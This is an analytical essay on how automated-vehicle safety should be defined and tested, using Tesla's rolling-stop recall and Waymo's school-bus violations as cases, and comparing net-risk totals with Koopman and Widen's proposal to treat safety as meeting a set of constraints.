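Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" steered, accelerated and braked under a human driver's supervision. Its "rolling stop" function let the car roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla listed seven conditions for this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The function had to be switched on in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The car had to have detected no relevant moving cars near the junction and no pedestrians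 or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the rolling-stop function. The function had been in use for 15 months, and Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to it. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues".

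Musk had a case, because a car at 5.6 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes hard will stop within about 1.7 metres. Koopman and Widen also imagine a study showing that rolling stops improve safety overall because fewer cars get hit from behind. But the conditions about other people depended on what the car detected. If the cameras missed a pedestrian, the software treated the junction as empty, and the car skipped the full stop that might have given the pedestrian time to get clear.

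If the car then hit that pedestrian, a good average safety record would be no defence. In American law, a driver who breaks a traffic rule without an excuse and hurts someone is usually automatically negligent. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that courts judge the particular case and that saving a thousand lives doesn't earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". They want computer drivers held to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible, and think a company that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it.

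Tesla intended the rolling stop, so it was not a malfunction under ISO 26262. The recall report describes the safety risk as a possible increase in collisions and doesn't treat breaking the law as a danger in itself. Tesla used the same reasoning in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, which covers manoeuvres that could infringe "local traffic laws or customs" and so make a collision more likely.

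### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

When a school bus in Texas stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends its stop arms, and the law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. Waymo did not intend its cars to break this law. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), a software fault contributed to incidents in which its cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on.

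| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | An Atlanta television station shows a Waymo driving round a stopped school bus |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo assures Austin's school district that software updates are in place |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes installing the fix that becomes the recall remedy |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo notifies NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 cars |
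| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opens its own inquiry |
| 25 March 2026 | Another Waymo passes a bus in Austin while children are boarding |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars |

Most of the published counts come from Austin, where cameras on the school buses record passing cars. The school district had counted 19 violations by the time it wrote a letter quoted in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Five of them came after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. Education Week (2026) reports that the district's total had reached 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools recorded six more.

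On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, as Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports. This would have kept the cars away from most school buses without improving the software. Waymo declined because it believed its software fix had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Its chief safety officer later stressed that no incident had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

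One incident supports both Waymo and its critics. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus picking up children in Austin at about 7.55 am on 12 January, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it.

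Six vehicles broke the law, and five of them presumably had human drivers. Waymo may therefore be right that people do worse, though a fair comparison would require knowing how often each kind of car meets a stopped bus. The incident also shows a weakness that better recognition software only partly addresses. The car had stopped correctly, but one wrong word from a person hundreds of miles away set it moving again.

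The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. If 23 cars pass a bus without hitting anyone, the chance of a collision on each pass could still be as high as 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In one of the Austin incidents, the car drove on while a student was crossing. Koopman and Widen also cite a crash in which a vehicle with driving automation switched on injured a child getting off a school bus.

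It is still unclear whether the fix worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo had finished installing it. The agency's filing conceals the total, according to the website Bot Mutiny (2026). Austin alone had at least 14 violations before the fix, so if NHTSA counted those, it must know of at least 15 later ones. The fix did not end the violations, but it may have reduced their rate, since the period before it covers only the first months of a school year and the period after it covers almost a full year. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026, but a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

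### Rules a car must not break and risks it must keep low

Regulators can test for such behaviour in two ways. A prescriptive test fails the vehicle if it breaks a rule once. A risk-based test gives each outcome a severity and fails the vehicle only if bad outcomes happen too often. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) combines the two in a proposal for approving automated vehicles by simulation.

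Under this scheme, an automated vehicle must never collide with anyone while all other road users behave reasonably, and a single such collision means the whole system fails. Following another car too closely is judged by a risk-based test instead, because a small gap is sometimes better than harsh braking. The test limits how many times per hour of use a given type of scenario may produce outcomes above a given severity.

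The vehicle must obey traffic rules if everybody else behaves reasonably, but if somebody does not, breaking a rule only adds to the severity score. Myers and Saigol base this on ordinary practice, in which nobody would normally prosecute a driver for crossing a line to avoid a crash.

Tesla's rolling stop would fail outright, because it was allowed only at junctions with no relevant traffic nearby, where a car has no emergency that could excuse breaking the rule. The Austin bus is a harder case. Applied literally, the scheme would subject the violation to the risk-based test because five other drivers were behaving unreasonably. That can't be the intention, since driving past the bus did not help the Waymo avoid any of them. The exception needs narrower wording to cover only violations that prevent something worse.

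Whether a rolling stop counts as safe can depend on the test used. Suppose that for every 100 million stop signs they encounter, cars that stop fully are involved in 40 rear-end collision injuries and 2 pedestrian injuries, while cars that roll through are involved in 25 and 5. Rolling through reduces total injuries from 42 to 30 but raises pedestrian injuries from 2 to 5. It therefore passes a risk-based test on total injuries but fails a prescriptive test that requires a full stop.

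A prescriptive test suits rules that other people rely on. A child getting off a school bus has learned that traffic will stop and cannot tell which cars have software that might not. But no driver, human or computer, is perfect over millions of encounters, so a company could never put a car on the road if a single lapse ruled it out. Koopman and Widen would prohibit software that breaks traffic law by design, but they allow for lapses by asking that cases of negligent driving in general be "vanishingly small" in number.

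NHTSA also uses recalls to address particular behaviours, features or faults, and has not historically assessed whether the vehicle as a whole is safer than a human driver. Waymo's low crash rate therefore did not prevent a recall over how its vehicles behaved around school buses.

### The evidence for fewer crashes

Waymo's crash rate appears to be low. Its own researchers have published two peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found a crash rate 55 per cent lower. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and made the comparison by type of crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) cite both in *Rise of the machines* and find them consistent with their own results. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and their study is a preprint submitted to a journal.

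Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact involving a driverless car, whereas people often don't report a dented bumper. To make the figures comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept the doubtful cases, which raises the robotaxis' crash count. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. They compared these with roughly 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four urban areas and years. The human figures exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

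| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
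| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

A ratio of 0.32 means 68 per cent fewer crashes, and the interval rules out a reduction of less than 60 per cent if chance is the only source of error. Waymo's cars were also probably hit from behind less often than human-driven cars, which eases the worry that robotaxis brake so oddly that other drivers run into them.

The comparison has sources of error besides chance. The judgement about what people would report is subjective. The human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it covers whole urban areas, so the San Francisco baseline includes Oakland, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Such differences matter because the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania varies about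 fivefold between types of road, according to Koopman and Widen. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there.

The injury figure also makes the technology look safer because the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to hurt. That is a real benefit unless empty robotaxis add traffic to the streets.

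The study provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but only 1.1 would be expected at the human rate, and an average driver would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. The data also end in December 2024, before the school-bus incidents, and the study would not have counted a car driving past a bus without hitting anyone.

Teoh and colleagues conclude that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people do in comparable areas, but add that this alone does not make them "safe". In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president is similarly cautious, calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

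### What a total can hide

The rows for pedestrians and cyclists show that even when the total is convincing, the data can reveal little about a particular group. The study contains only three crashes between Waymos and cyclists, which is too few to tell whether cyclists are in 60 per cent fewer crashes with Waymos than with human drivers, or nearly four times as many.

Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve the number of road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. With 100 deaths to begin with, 18 of them pedestrians, the change would look like this:

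| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 18 | 36 |
| Everyone else | 82 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Pedestrians now account for 72 per cent of deaths instead of 18 per cent. Almost all the benefit goes to people inside vehicles, while people on foot bear most of the risk without having chosen to use the technology. This could happen if the software were excellent at avoiding other cars but poor at detecting people in the dark.

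Risk can also shift between neighbourhoods. Of the San Francisco fire department's 74 reports of robotaxi interference, 11 (15 per cent) came from in or around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district in the city centre. Koopman and Widen think the district's hardships explain why it is one of the busiest places for emergency services in the country. With more fire engines on the street, a robotaxi is more likely to get in the way of one. Companies presumably operated there because it is downtown.

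These figures don't show that robotaxis behave worse in the Tenderloin than elsewhere. If the district also had 15 per cent of the city's emergency calls, its rate per call would match the city average. Its residents would still bear a large share of the risk, and whether that is fair may depend partly on how many of them ride in robotaxis.

A total may even hide that the automation itself increases risk. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and newer cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 over the same distance when people drive them. If switching on an automated driving feature raises the newer cars' crash rate by 11 per cent, they have about 89. The manufacturer can truthfully say that its cars crash less than average, although they would crash even less with the feature off. The 11 per cent is an estimate from a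 study of early users of one such feature.

### Whether a lower total should be enough

The German government's Ethics Commission on automated driving, which reported in 2017, gave the idea of a positive risk balance much of its influence. The commission's second rule, as Koopman and Widen quote it, is that licensing automated systems is not justifiable unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Its third rule allows risks that technology cannot avoid, provided the risk balance is positive. The German car industry in particular made a positive risk balance its guiding principle.

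The Commission did not consider lower total harm sufficient. Its ninth rule rejects trading one life for another in an unavoidable crash, and forbids sacrificing people who do not directly benefit from the automation, such as a bystander on the pavement. The Commission conceded, however, that reducing the number of innocent people hurt might sometimes be justifiable. A 2020 European Commission report went further and recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before.

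Koopman and Widen's argument against relying on the total is partly practical. Americans drive about 74 million miles for every road death, so a new fleet cannot show that it saves lives until it has driven hundreds of millions of miles, and each software update changes what the figures describe. Their other objection is that some outcomes would be unacceptable even if the total were known. They ask whether anyone would welcome a 50 per cent fall in deaths if every person harmed was a child getting on or off a school bus. They treat a positive risk balance as necessary and add five other requirements:

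- no net shift of risk onto vulnerable groups
- hardly any negligent driving
- compliance with the industry's own safety standards
- acceptable risk for each behaviour separately
- attention to ethics and equity, including who takes the blame

Public expectations may be higher still. One cited study found that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard".

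Every additional requirement takes time to meet, and people die in ordinary traffic in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), from the research organisation RAND, made this case and popularised the view that cars even 10 per cent better than human drivers should go on the road. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (2026), which represents state safety officials, complains that people expect robotaxis to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

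In the pedestrian example, suppose engineers need two years to bring pedestrian deaths back down to 18 a year, which would reduce the total to 32.

| Choice | All deaths over ten years | Pedestrian deaths over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human drivers | 1,000 | 180 |
| Release now and never fix the problem | 500 | 360 |
| Wait two years and release the fixed version | 456 | 180 |
| Release now and fix the problem after two years | 356 | 216 |

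If the company would reliably fix the problem without being required to, insisting on the fix before release results in 100 more deaths. With early release, 36 pedestrians die and 136 other people are saved, which some will consider clearly worthwhile and others unjust. If the company would fix the problem only when required to, waiting saves lives overall, as long as the delay is less than about two years and eight months. The argument about delay depends heavily on whether the company makes repairs after release and whether they work. Waymo's experience with school buses is a reason for caution, since violations continued after the company had twice told Austin or the public that its updates had improved matters.

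The table also assumes that automated cars replace all others on the first day, but real fleets start small. Waymo drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024, and human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over that distance, so a year's delay at that stage would have directly led to very few extra deaths. Supporters of early release can answer that a delay now also postpones the time when such cars are common, which is when they would save the most lives.

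### Gain and Guard

A compromise could require that total harm fall compared with human driving in similar conditions, and that no identifiable group face more risk than human drivers already impose on it. The car that cuts deaths from 100 to 50 meets the first condition but not the second, because pedestrian deaths rise from 18 to 36. A car that cuts deaths to 60, including 15 pedestrians, would meet both.

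The rule would therefore approve the car with 60 deaths and reject the one with 50. The ten extra deaths are a real drawback, and anyone who cares only about the total will object to the rule. The justification is that those deaths would be among people who would still be much safer than they are today, whereas the other car would double the danger to people who get nothing in return.

Someone has to name the protected groups in advance, because almost any change makes somebody worse off if the population is divided finely enough, and a rule protecting every possible group would block almost every change. Pedestrians, cyclists, road workers and children at school buses are reasonable candidates, because they are easily hurt and mostly gain little from the robotaxis that pass them.

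The guard also needs a burden of proof. Waymo's record with cyclists neither proves an increase in risk nor rules one out. With ten times as many miles and the same crash rate, the interval would narrow from 0.38–3.69 to about 0.8–1.7, which is still consistent with either an increase or no increase. A regulator would wait for years if it required proof of no increase before release, and many cyclists might get hurt if it waited for proof of an increase before acting. It could instead let a company expand its fleet in stages, allowing each expansion only if the worst plausible figure for each group has come down.

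Injury statistics will never be adequate for the smallest groups of road users, but traffic rules can help protect them. Nobody should have to wait until enough children have been injured at bus stops to compare two injury rates. Using the cameras on their buses, Austin's schools showed within a few months that Waymo's cars were breaking the law.

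## Koopman and Widen's proposal: safety as meeting a set of constraints

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, one of which will usually be a limit on total risk. For example, if the constraints were that total harm must fall and that no protected group may face more risk, a car that met only one of them would fail. Koopman and Widen call their definitions the start of a discussion and think UL 4600 would benefit from adopting them.

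### Six new definitions

Each definition in the table builds on those above it.

| Term | Existing definition | Koopman and Widen's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | UL 4600: a substantive adverse outcome, from property damage to human death | Any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and "negative societal externalities" |
| Risk | ISO 26262: the probability of harm combined with its severity | The probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders |
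| Safety constraint | None | A limit that stakeholders' requirements impose on risk or on other aspects of the system |
| Safety engineering | None | A methodical process for making sure that a system meets all its safety constraints throughout its life |
| Safety case | UL 4600: a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment" | A structured argument that safety engineering has made the system meet a comprehensive set of safety constraints |
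| Acceptable | UL 4600: sufficient to achieve the overall risk set in the safety case | Meeting all safety constraints, as a safety case shows |

The new definition of loss drops the word "substantive" and adds externalities, such as a robotaxi holding up a fire engine. Koopman and Widen explain in a note that a loss counts no matter who is to blame. In their earlier paper on net risk, they imagine a fleet of robotaxis that are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars. If the other driver is at fault every time, a company that counts only the crashes it caused can report a perfect record. Koopman and Widen want robotaxis to do better than human drivers both in the crashes they cause and in crashes overall.

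Koopman and Widen's definition of risk replaces severity with "importance to stakeholders" and covers patterns of events as well as single events. Ten broken wrists scattered across a city have the same total severity as ten among the pupils of one school for the blind, but people may reasonably consider the injuries at the school much worse. Koopman and Widen add that a consequence might be an overriding concern no matter how improbable it is.

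Koopman and Widen's central term is "safety constraint". The engineer Nancy Leveson had used constraints in safety analysis long before, but the road-vehicle standards that Koopman and Widen summarise don't define the term. They treat absence of unreasonable risk and positive risk balance as two possible constraints among others. A constraint can also limit what the software may choose to do, for instance by forbidding the car to steer into anyone not already in danger once harm to somebody looks likely. A car that could avoid a tree only by hitting a pedestrian would then have to hit the tree, even with several passengers aboard. Koopman and Widen concede that this is probably not the best policy on a purely utilitarian view, but it is fairly easy to define and build.

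Safety engineering must include at least hazard analysis, risk assessment, risk mitigation, validation and feedback from the field. A developer who drives ten million test miles without analysing hazards, or who stops investigating incidents after release, has therefore not done safety engineering.

The proposal also changes "valid" to "sound" in the definition of a safety case. In logic, a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. If a safety case assumes that the delivery robots never encounter snow, its argument may still be valid once they do, but it is no longer sound.

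The change to "acceptable" means the people who write a safety case no longer set their own target. They have to show that the vehicle meets limits from stakeholders.

The published figure contains only these six definitions and does not define hazard. Koopman and Widen criticise "hazardous event", "severity", "malfunctioning" and "harm" in the text, but they don't redefine them either. A note broadens hazard analysis to cover all safety constraints, but without a new definition of hazard, engineers are left unsure what to look for. If they used ISO 26262's definition, they would look for malfunctions and miss a car that rolls through stop signs by design. A hazard could be defined as anything that could make the system violate a constraint, but it is unclear how far hazard analysis could cover the constraints that Koopman and Widen describe as difficult to express as hazards.

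### Several limits instead of one total

In simplified form, engineers taking the older view multiply the probability *p* of each harm by its severity *s*, add up the results and reduce the total until it is tolerable:

*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ ≤ tolerable risk

Neither ISO 26262 nor UL 4600 requires this sum, but claims that a car is "safer than a human driver" usually rest on a total of this kind. Under the new view, a design is acceptable only if every quantity *g* that stakeholders care about stays within its limit *L*:

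*g*₁ ≤ *L*₁ and *g*₂ ≤ *L*₂ and … and *g*ₘ ≤ *L*ₘ

One of these quantities would normally be total risk, and another might be the number of injuries to cyclists. Traffic rules fit the same form if engineers count unjustified violations and set the limit at or near zero.

Suppose the operator of the thousand delivery robots compares three versions of the software. The weaving version steers round people without slowing down, which works well if they can see it coming. The jaywalking version crosses empty roads on a red signal, so it spends less time among people waiting at the kerb. The stopping version halts and beeps whenever someone is near, and occasionally trips up the person behind it. There are three constraints:

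- injuries must cost no more than £100,000 a year, at £150,000 for a broken hip and £500 for a bruise
- blind pedestrians must suffer no more than 0.1 broken hips a year
- the software must never choose to cross on red

| Version | Broken hips a year | Of these, blind pedestrians | Bruises a year | Cost of injuries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 | £46,350 | Fails on blind pedestrians |
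| Jaywalking | 0.4 | 0.05 | 3.6 | £61,800 | Fails on red signals |
| Stopping | 0.6 | 0.08 | 5.4 | £92,700 | Passes |

If total risk were the only test, all three versions would be tolerable and the weaving one would be best. With all three constraints, only the stopping version is acceptable, although it has twice the total risk of the weaving one. Compared with the weaving version, it prevents 0.12 broken hips a year among blind people and causes 0.42 more among everybody else, or 3.5 for each one prevented.

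The operator could instead keep a single total and give injuries to blind people more weight. If each of their broken hips counts four times, the weaving version scores 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.90 and the stopping version 0.52 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.84, so the operator would choose the stopping version. But if an update to the weaving version then eliminated broken hips among sighted pedestrians, its score would fall to 0.80 and the operator would choose it again, even though blind people were no safer. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects to weighted totals because they let one group's safety concerns override another's.

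He compares constraints to air and water, since a person shut in a room needs enough of both and extra air doesn't relieve thirst. He takes the approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". It means setting a threshold for each requirement and accepting a solution that meets them all, with any improvement beyond the thresholds optional.

This makes the proposal less demanding than British practice in one respect. ALARP requires the robots' operator to fit a £200 side sensor if the injuries it prevents are worth more than it costs, whereas satisficing lets the operator leave it off if the robots already meet every threshold. Koopman and Widen allow for this by naming ALARP as a possible criterion for each behaviour, but it applies only if somebody adds it to the list. But ALARP can be too lenient with new technology. Koopman and Widen point out that there may be no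 practicable way to reduce a risk to a level that stakeholders accept. A firm threshold would keep a product with such a risk off the road.

### Why the wording matters to them

A looser reading of the existing definitions could cover many of the same problems. For example, engineers could treat a robotaxi blocking an ambulance as "unintended behaviour" under ISO 26262, and patients as people the robotaxi might harm. Koopman and Widen reject this solution because companies that see a standard mainly as something to comply with have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest reading. They also think a standard's meaning should be explicit in its text, so that readers don't depend on separate, non-binding guidance.

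The same incentive would apply to the new terms. A company could consult a friendly advisory panel, adopt a few easy constraints and call the set "comprehensive". Still, a list of constraints makes an omission easier to spot. If a robotaxi company's safety case has no constraint about emergency vehicles, a fire chief can point that out without knowing about integrity levels.

Koopman and Widen drop "given environment" so that a safety case also has to cover what happens beyond the design limits. Removing the phrase would bring UL 4600's definition closer to the standard's existing scope. UL (2023) allows developers to exclude snow from the operational design domain, but they must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. In UL's example, developers argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane if unforecast snow arrives, and that this will happen too rarely to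 matter much. The standard also covers a fire scene with hoses, falling debris and a crowd in the road.

Koopman and Widen prefer "acceptable safety" to "safe" because "acceptable" raises the question of who has to accept it. Koopman has since argued that there is a gap between the absence of unreasonable risk and acceptable safety. In the June 2025 slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks whether people would rather eat something poisonous, non-toxic or edible. The absence of unreasonable risk corresponds to "non-toxic" because in practice it means that a car isn't dangerous enough for a recall.

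Koopman illustrates the difference in a later essay by imagining a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars miss subtle signs of danger and rely too much on quick reactions, but they have no specific defect that a recall could fix. They could pass the usual test for unreasonable risk even though the roads had become more dangerous, because most human drivers are older and safer than an 18-year-old.

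### Later versions of the proposal

The June 2025 slides repeat the six definitions word for word, still without one for hazard. Koopman's 2025 book extends the approach to "embodied AI", meaning machines that use AI to act in the physical world, such as household robots and smart medical devices. In a talk about the book, *Embodied AI Safety*, Koopman again calls for a move from optimising risk to satisfying many constraints.

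In *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, a podcast interview about the book, Koopman, White and White discuss rental scooters that braked suddenly and threw their riders. Koopman doesn't remember the exact cause, so he supposes that the software applied the brakes when a payment failed, without checking whether the scooter was moving. In that case, the scooter could have met every written requirement and still thrown its rider, because no requirement limited how hard it could brake at speed.

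Such a limit would protect riders regardless of why the scooter braked. But somebody has to think of the limit first, and a list of constraints can be as incomplete as a list of hazards. In the interview, Koopman also describes hazard and risk analysis in conventional terms, so his constraints supplement that analysis.

The essay on "safe enough" gives eight example constraints. Most are set by comparison with people, so a vehicle has to be reasonably good but not perfect.

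| Constraint | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Statistical harm is no worse than with comparable human-driven vehicles |
| Defensive driving | The vehicle avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver |
| No risk transfer | No identifiable group of road users faces substantially more risk |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | The vehicle has no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall |
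| Road rules | The vehicle obeys them unless circumstances justify a deviation |
| Non-negligence | The vehicle does nothing that could cost a human driver their licence |
| Industry standards | The vehicle conforms to safety and security standards |
| Transport system | The vehicles do not increase the total harm from travel |

*Defining Safe Enough for AVs*, a podcast by Koopman and the journalist Junko Yoshida, gives a slightly different list, which includes not blocking fire trucks and leaves out the transport system. A list of examples can vary, but the proposed safety case has to cover a "comprehensive" set, and Koopman and Widen provide no test for whether a set is complete.

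### Who sets the limits, and what happens when they conflict

The definition of a safety constraint implies that developers must identify the stakeholders whom losses might affect. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) lists the car and insurance industries, regulators, legislators, road users and consumer advocates. A heart patient waiting at home for an ambulance doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, although the definition would include her. Koopman and Widen suggest that IEEE 7000, a standard process for addressing ethical concerns during design, could help identify such people's concerns, but they knew of no jurisdiction that required it.

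Koopman wants stakeholders to have a say in the thresholds and in how to measure performance against them, but he does not explain who decides if the stakeholders disagree. A developer that chooses whom to consult could keep much of the freedom UL 4600 gives it now.

"Importance to stakeholders" has no unit or scale. Koopman raises this problem when he asks how a design team should assign a consequence to blocking a fire truck, and he answers that rules and regulations help. But where no rule exists, two teams could calculate different risks from the same crash records.

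This approach could also count the same pattern of harm twice. In the robot example, injuries concentrated among blind people would violate a separate constraint, and they could also raise the total risk because the pattern matters to stakeholders. The total would then no longer be a plain measure of injuries that outsiders could compare with human driving. It would be clearer to keep the total in ordinary units and handle patterns through separate constraints.

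Constraints can also rule out every available design. Suppose wheelchair users ask that no robot stand at a kerb for more than 20 seconds, and red signals last up to a minute. The stopping and weaving versions fail because they wait for the signal. The jaywalking version doesn't wait, but it still breaks the rule about red signals, so none of the three is acceptable under the definition. Koopman doesn't allow one aspect of safety to fall below its threshold to improve another, so the operator would need a new design, or somebody would have to relax a limit.

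Some constraints allow for conflicts in advance. The one on road rules permits justified deviations, so a car could cross a solid line to let an ambulance through. Other conflicts, such as one between sparing blind pedestrians and sparing everybody else, still require a trade-off, which people have to make when they set the thresholds. That may be better than leaving a company's engineers to hide the trade-off in a weighted total.

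Meeting many constraints is also harder to demonstrate than meeting one. Suppose a vehicle satisfies all eight of Koopman's constraints, and the test for each would wrongly fail it one time in twenty. If the errors are independent, the vehicle passes all eight tests only about 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸). More lenient tests would reduce these wrongful failures, but would also pass more vehicles that violate a constraint.

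### Whether every objection becomes a safety problem

The broadest of the eight constraints concerns the transport system. Koopman and Widen worry that robotaxis could draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, so Koopman prefers to measure deaths per head of population instead of per mile. If robotaxis were 20 per cent safer per mile than existing cars but people travelled 50 per cent further, total harm would rise by 20 per cent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2).

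A reader of the essay replied that extra trips also have value for the people who make them. The reader argued that a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on American interstate highways would also reduce crashes, but that society would not and should not accept it. The constraint is also awkward for a manufacturer, which can improve its cars' braking but has little control over how much people in a city travel or whether the city funds its buses.

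Koopman and Widen admit that some of their ethical criteria might "stray a bit far afield from traditional functional and system safety". They defend including these criteria on the grounds that they affect design and deployment decisions relevant to safety. They also note that an engineer can give some kinds of loss a very low severity. That helps when adding up risks, but it doesn't stop a stakeholder from making a minor loss the basis of a constraint that the vehicle must meet.

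Taken literally, the definitions put almost no limit on what counts as a safety issue. If robotaxis put taxi drivers out of work, that is an adverse outcome for society and therefore arguably a loss. If a drivers' union then demanded a limit on fleet size, that limit would count as a safety constraint. Koopman evidently doesn't intend this, because he sets aside concerns about job losses as beyond the scope of his essay. He also puts passenger comfort, service for people with limited mobility, and profitability in a separate group of constraints needed for "practical success". But the six definitions don't distinguish that group from safety constraints.

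Koopman suggests that people judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves, and he asks whether manufacturers should treat these judgements as a further constraint. The June slides repeat the hypothesis but omit the question. A company would be wise to take such judgements seriously, since they can reveal a mistake that doesn't show up in crash statistics. But if they were a constraint, a car's safety would depend partly on which crashes reached the news.

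A narrower definition could count a requirement as a safety constraint only if breaking it might injure someone, or if it comes from a law meant to protect people from injury. Requirements not to delay ambulances or illegally pass school buses would still count, but requirements to avoid job losses or slow taxi service would not. Stakeholders could still object to those effects, but only on grounds other than safety.

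### No sign yet of adoption in UL 4600

Koopman is well placed to promote the new definitions because he worked with UL to develop UL 4600. But the standard's third edition dates from March 2023, before the proposal, and a catalogue still listed it as current in June 2026. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as an argument about a particular application in a specified environment. In May 2025, Koopman proposed in his newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, adapting UL 4600 into an objective and repeatable standard for regulators.

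Adopting the definitions would require changes beyond the standard's glossary. UL excludes legal, policy and ethical issues from the standard, including what level of risk society accepts and how to compare the severity of different losses, but the new definitions of "acceptable" and "risk" depend on both. UL could keep its exclusions if the constraints in safety cases came from another source, such as legislation or a regulator's rules.

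## Three alternatives: wider harm, hazard as a system state, and more criteria for unreasonable risk

Others agree with Koopman and Widen that the existing definitions are too narrow, but would change them differently. A group at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany keeps the usual definition of risk and widens the meaning of harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, redefines hazard and does not use probability. Waymo keeps the car industry's definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and has published the criteria it uses to decide whether its cars meet that definition.

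### Harm as a violated value

The Braunschweig group defines risk as Guide 51 does, by the probability and severity of harm. Nolte and colleagues point out that this definition can cover much more than injuries, depending on what counts as harm. They extend harm to any violation of stakeholders' values, such as physical wellbeing, mobility or legality. They define values as standards that guide what people do and that people rank by importance.

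On this definition, Tesla's rolling stop did harm every time a car used it, because it broke the law even when nobody was near. A delivery robot that parks on a dropped kerb and forces a wheelchair user to turn back harms her mobility without touching her. The operator can estimate how often this happens and how serious it is, and treat it as a risk just as it would a physical injury.

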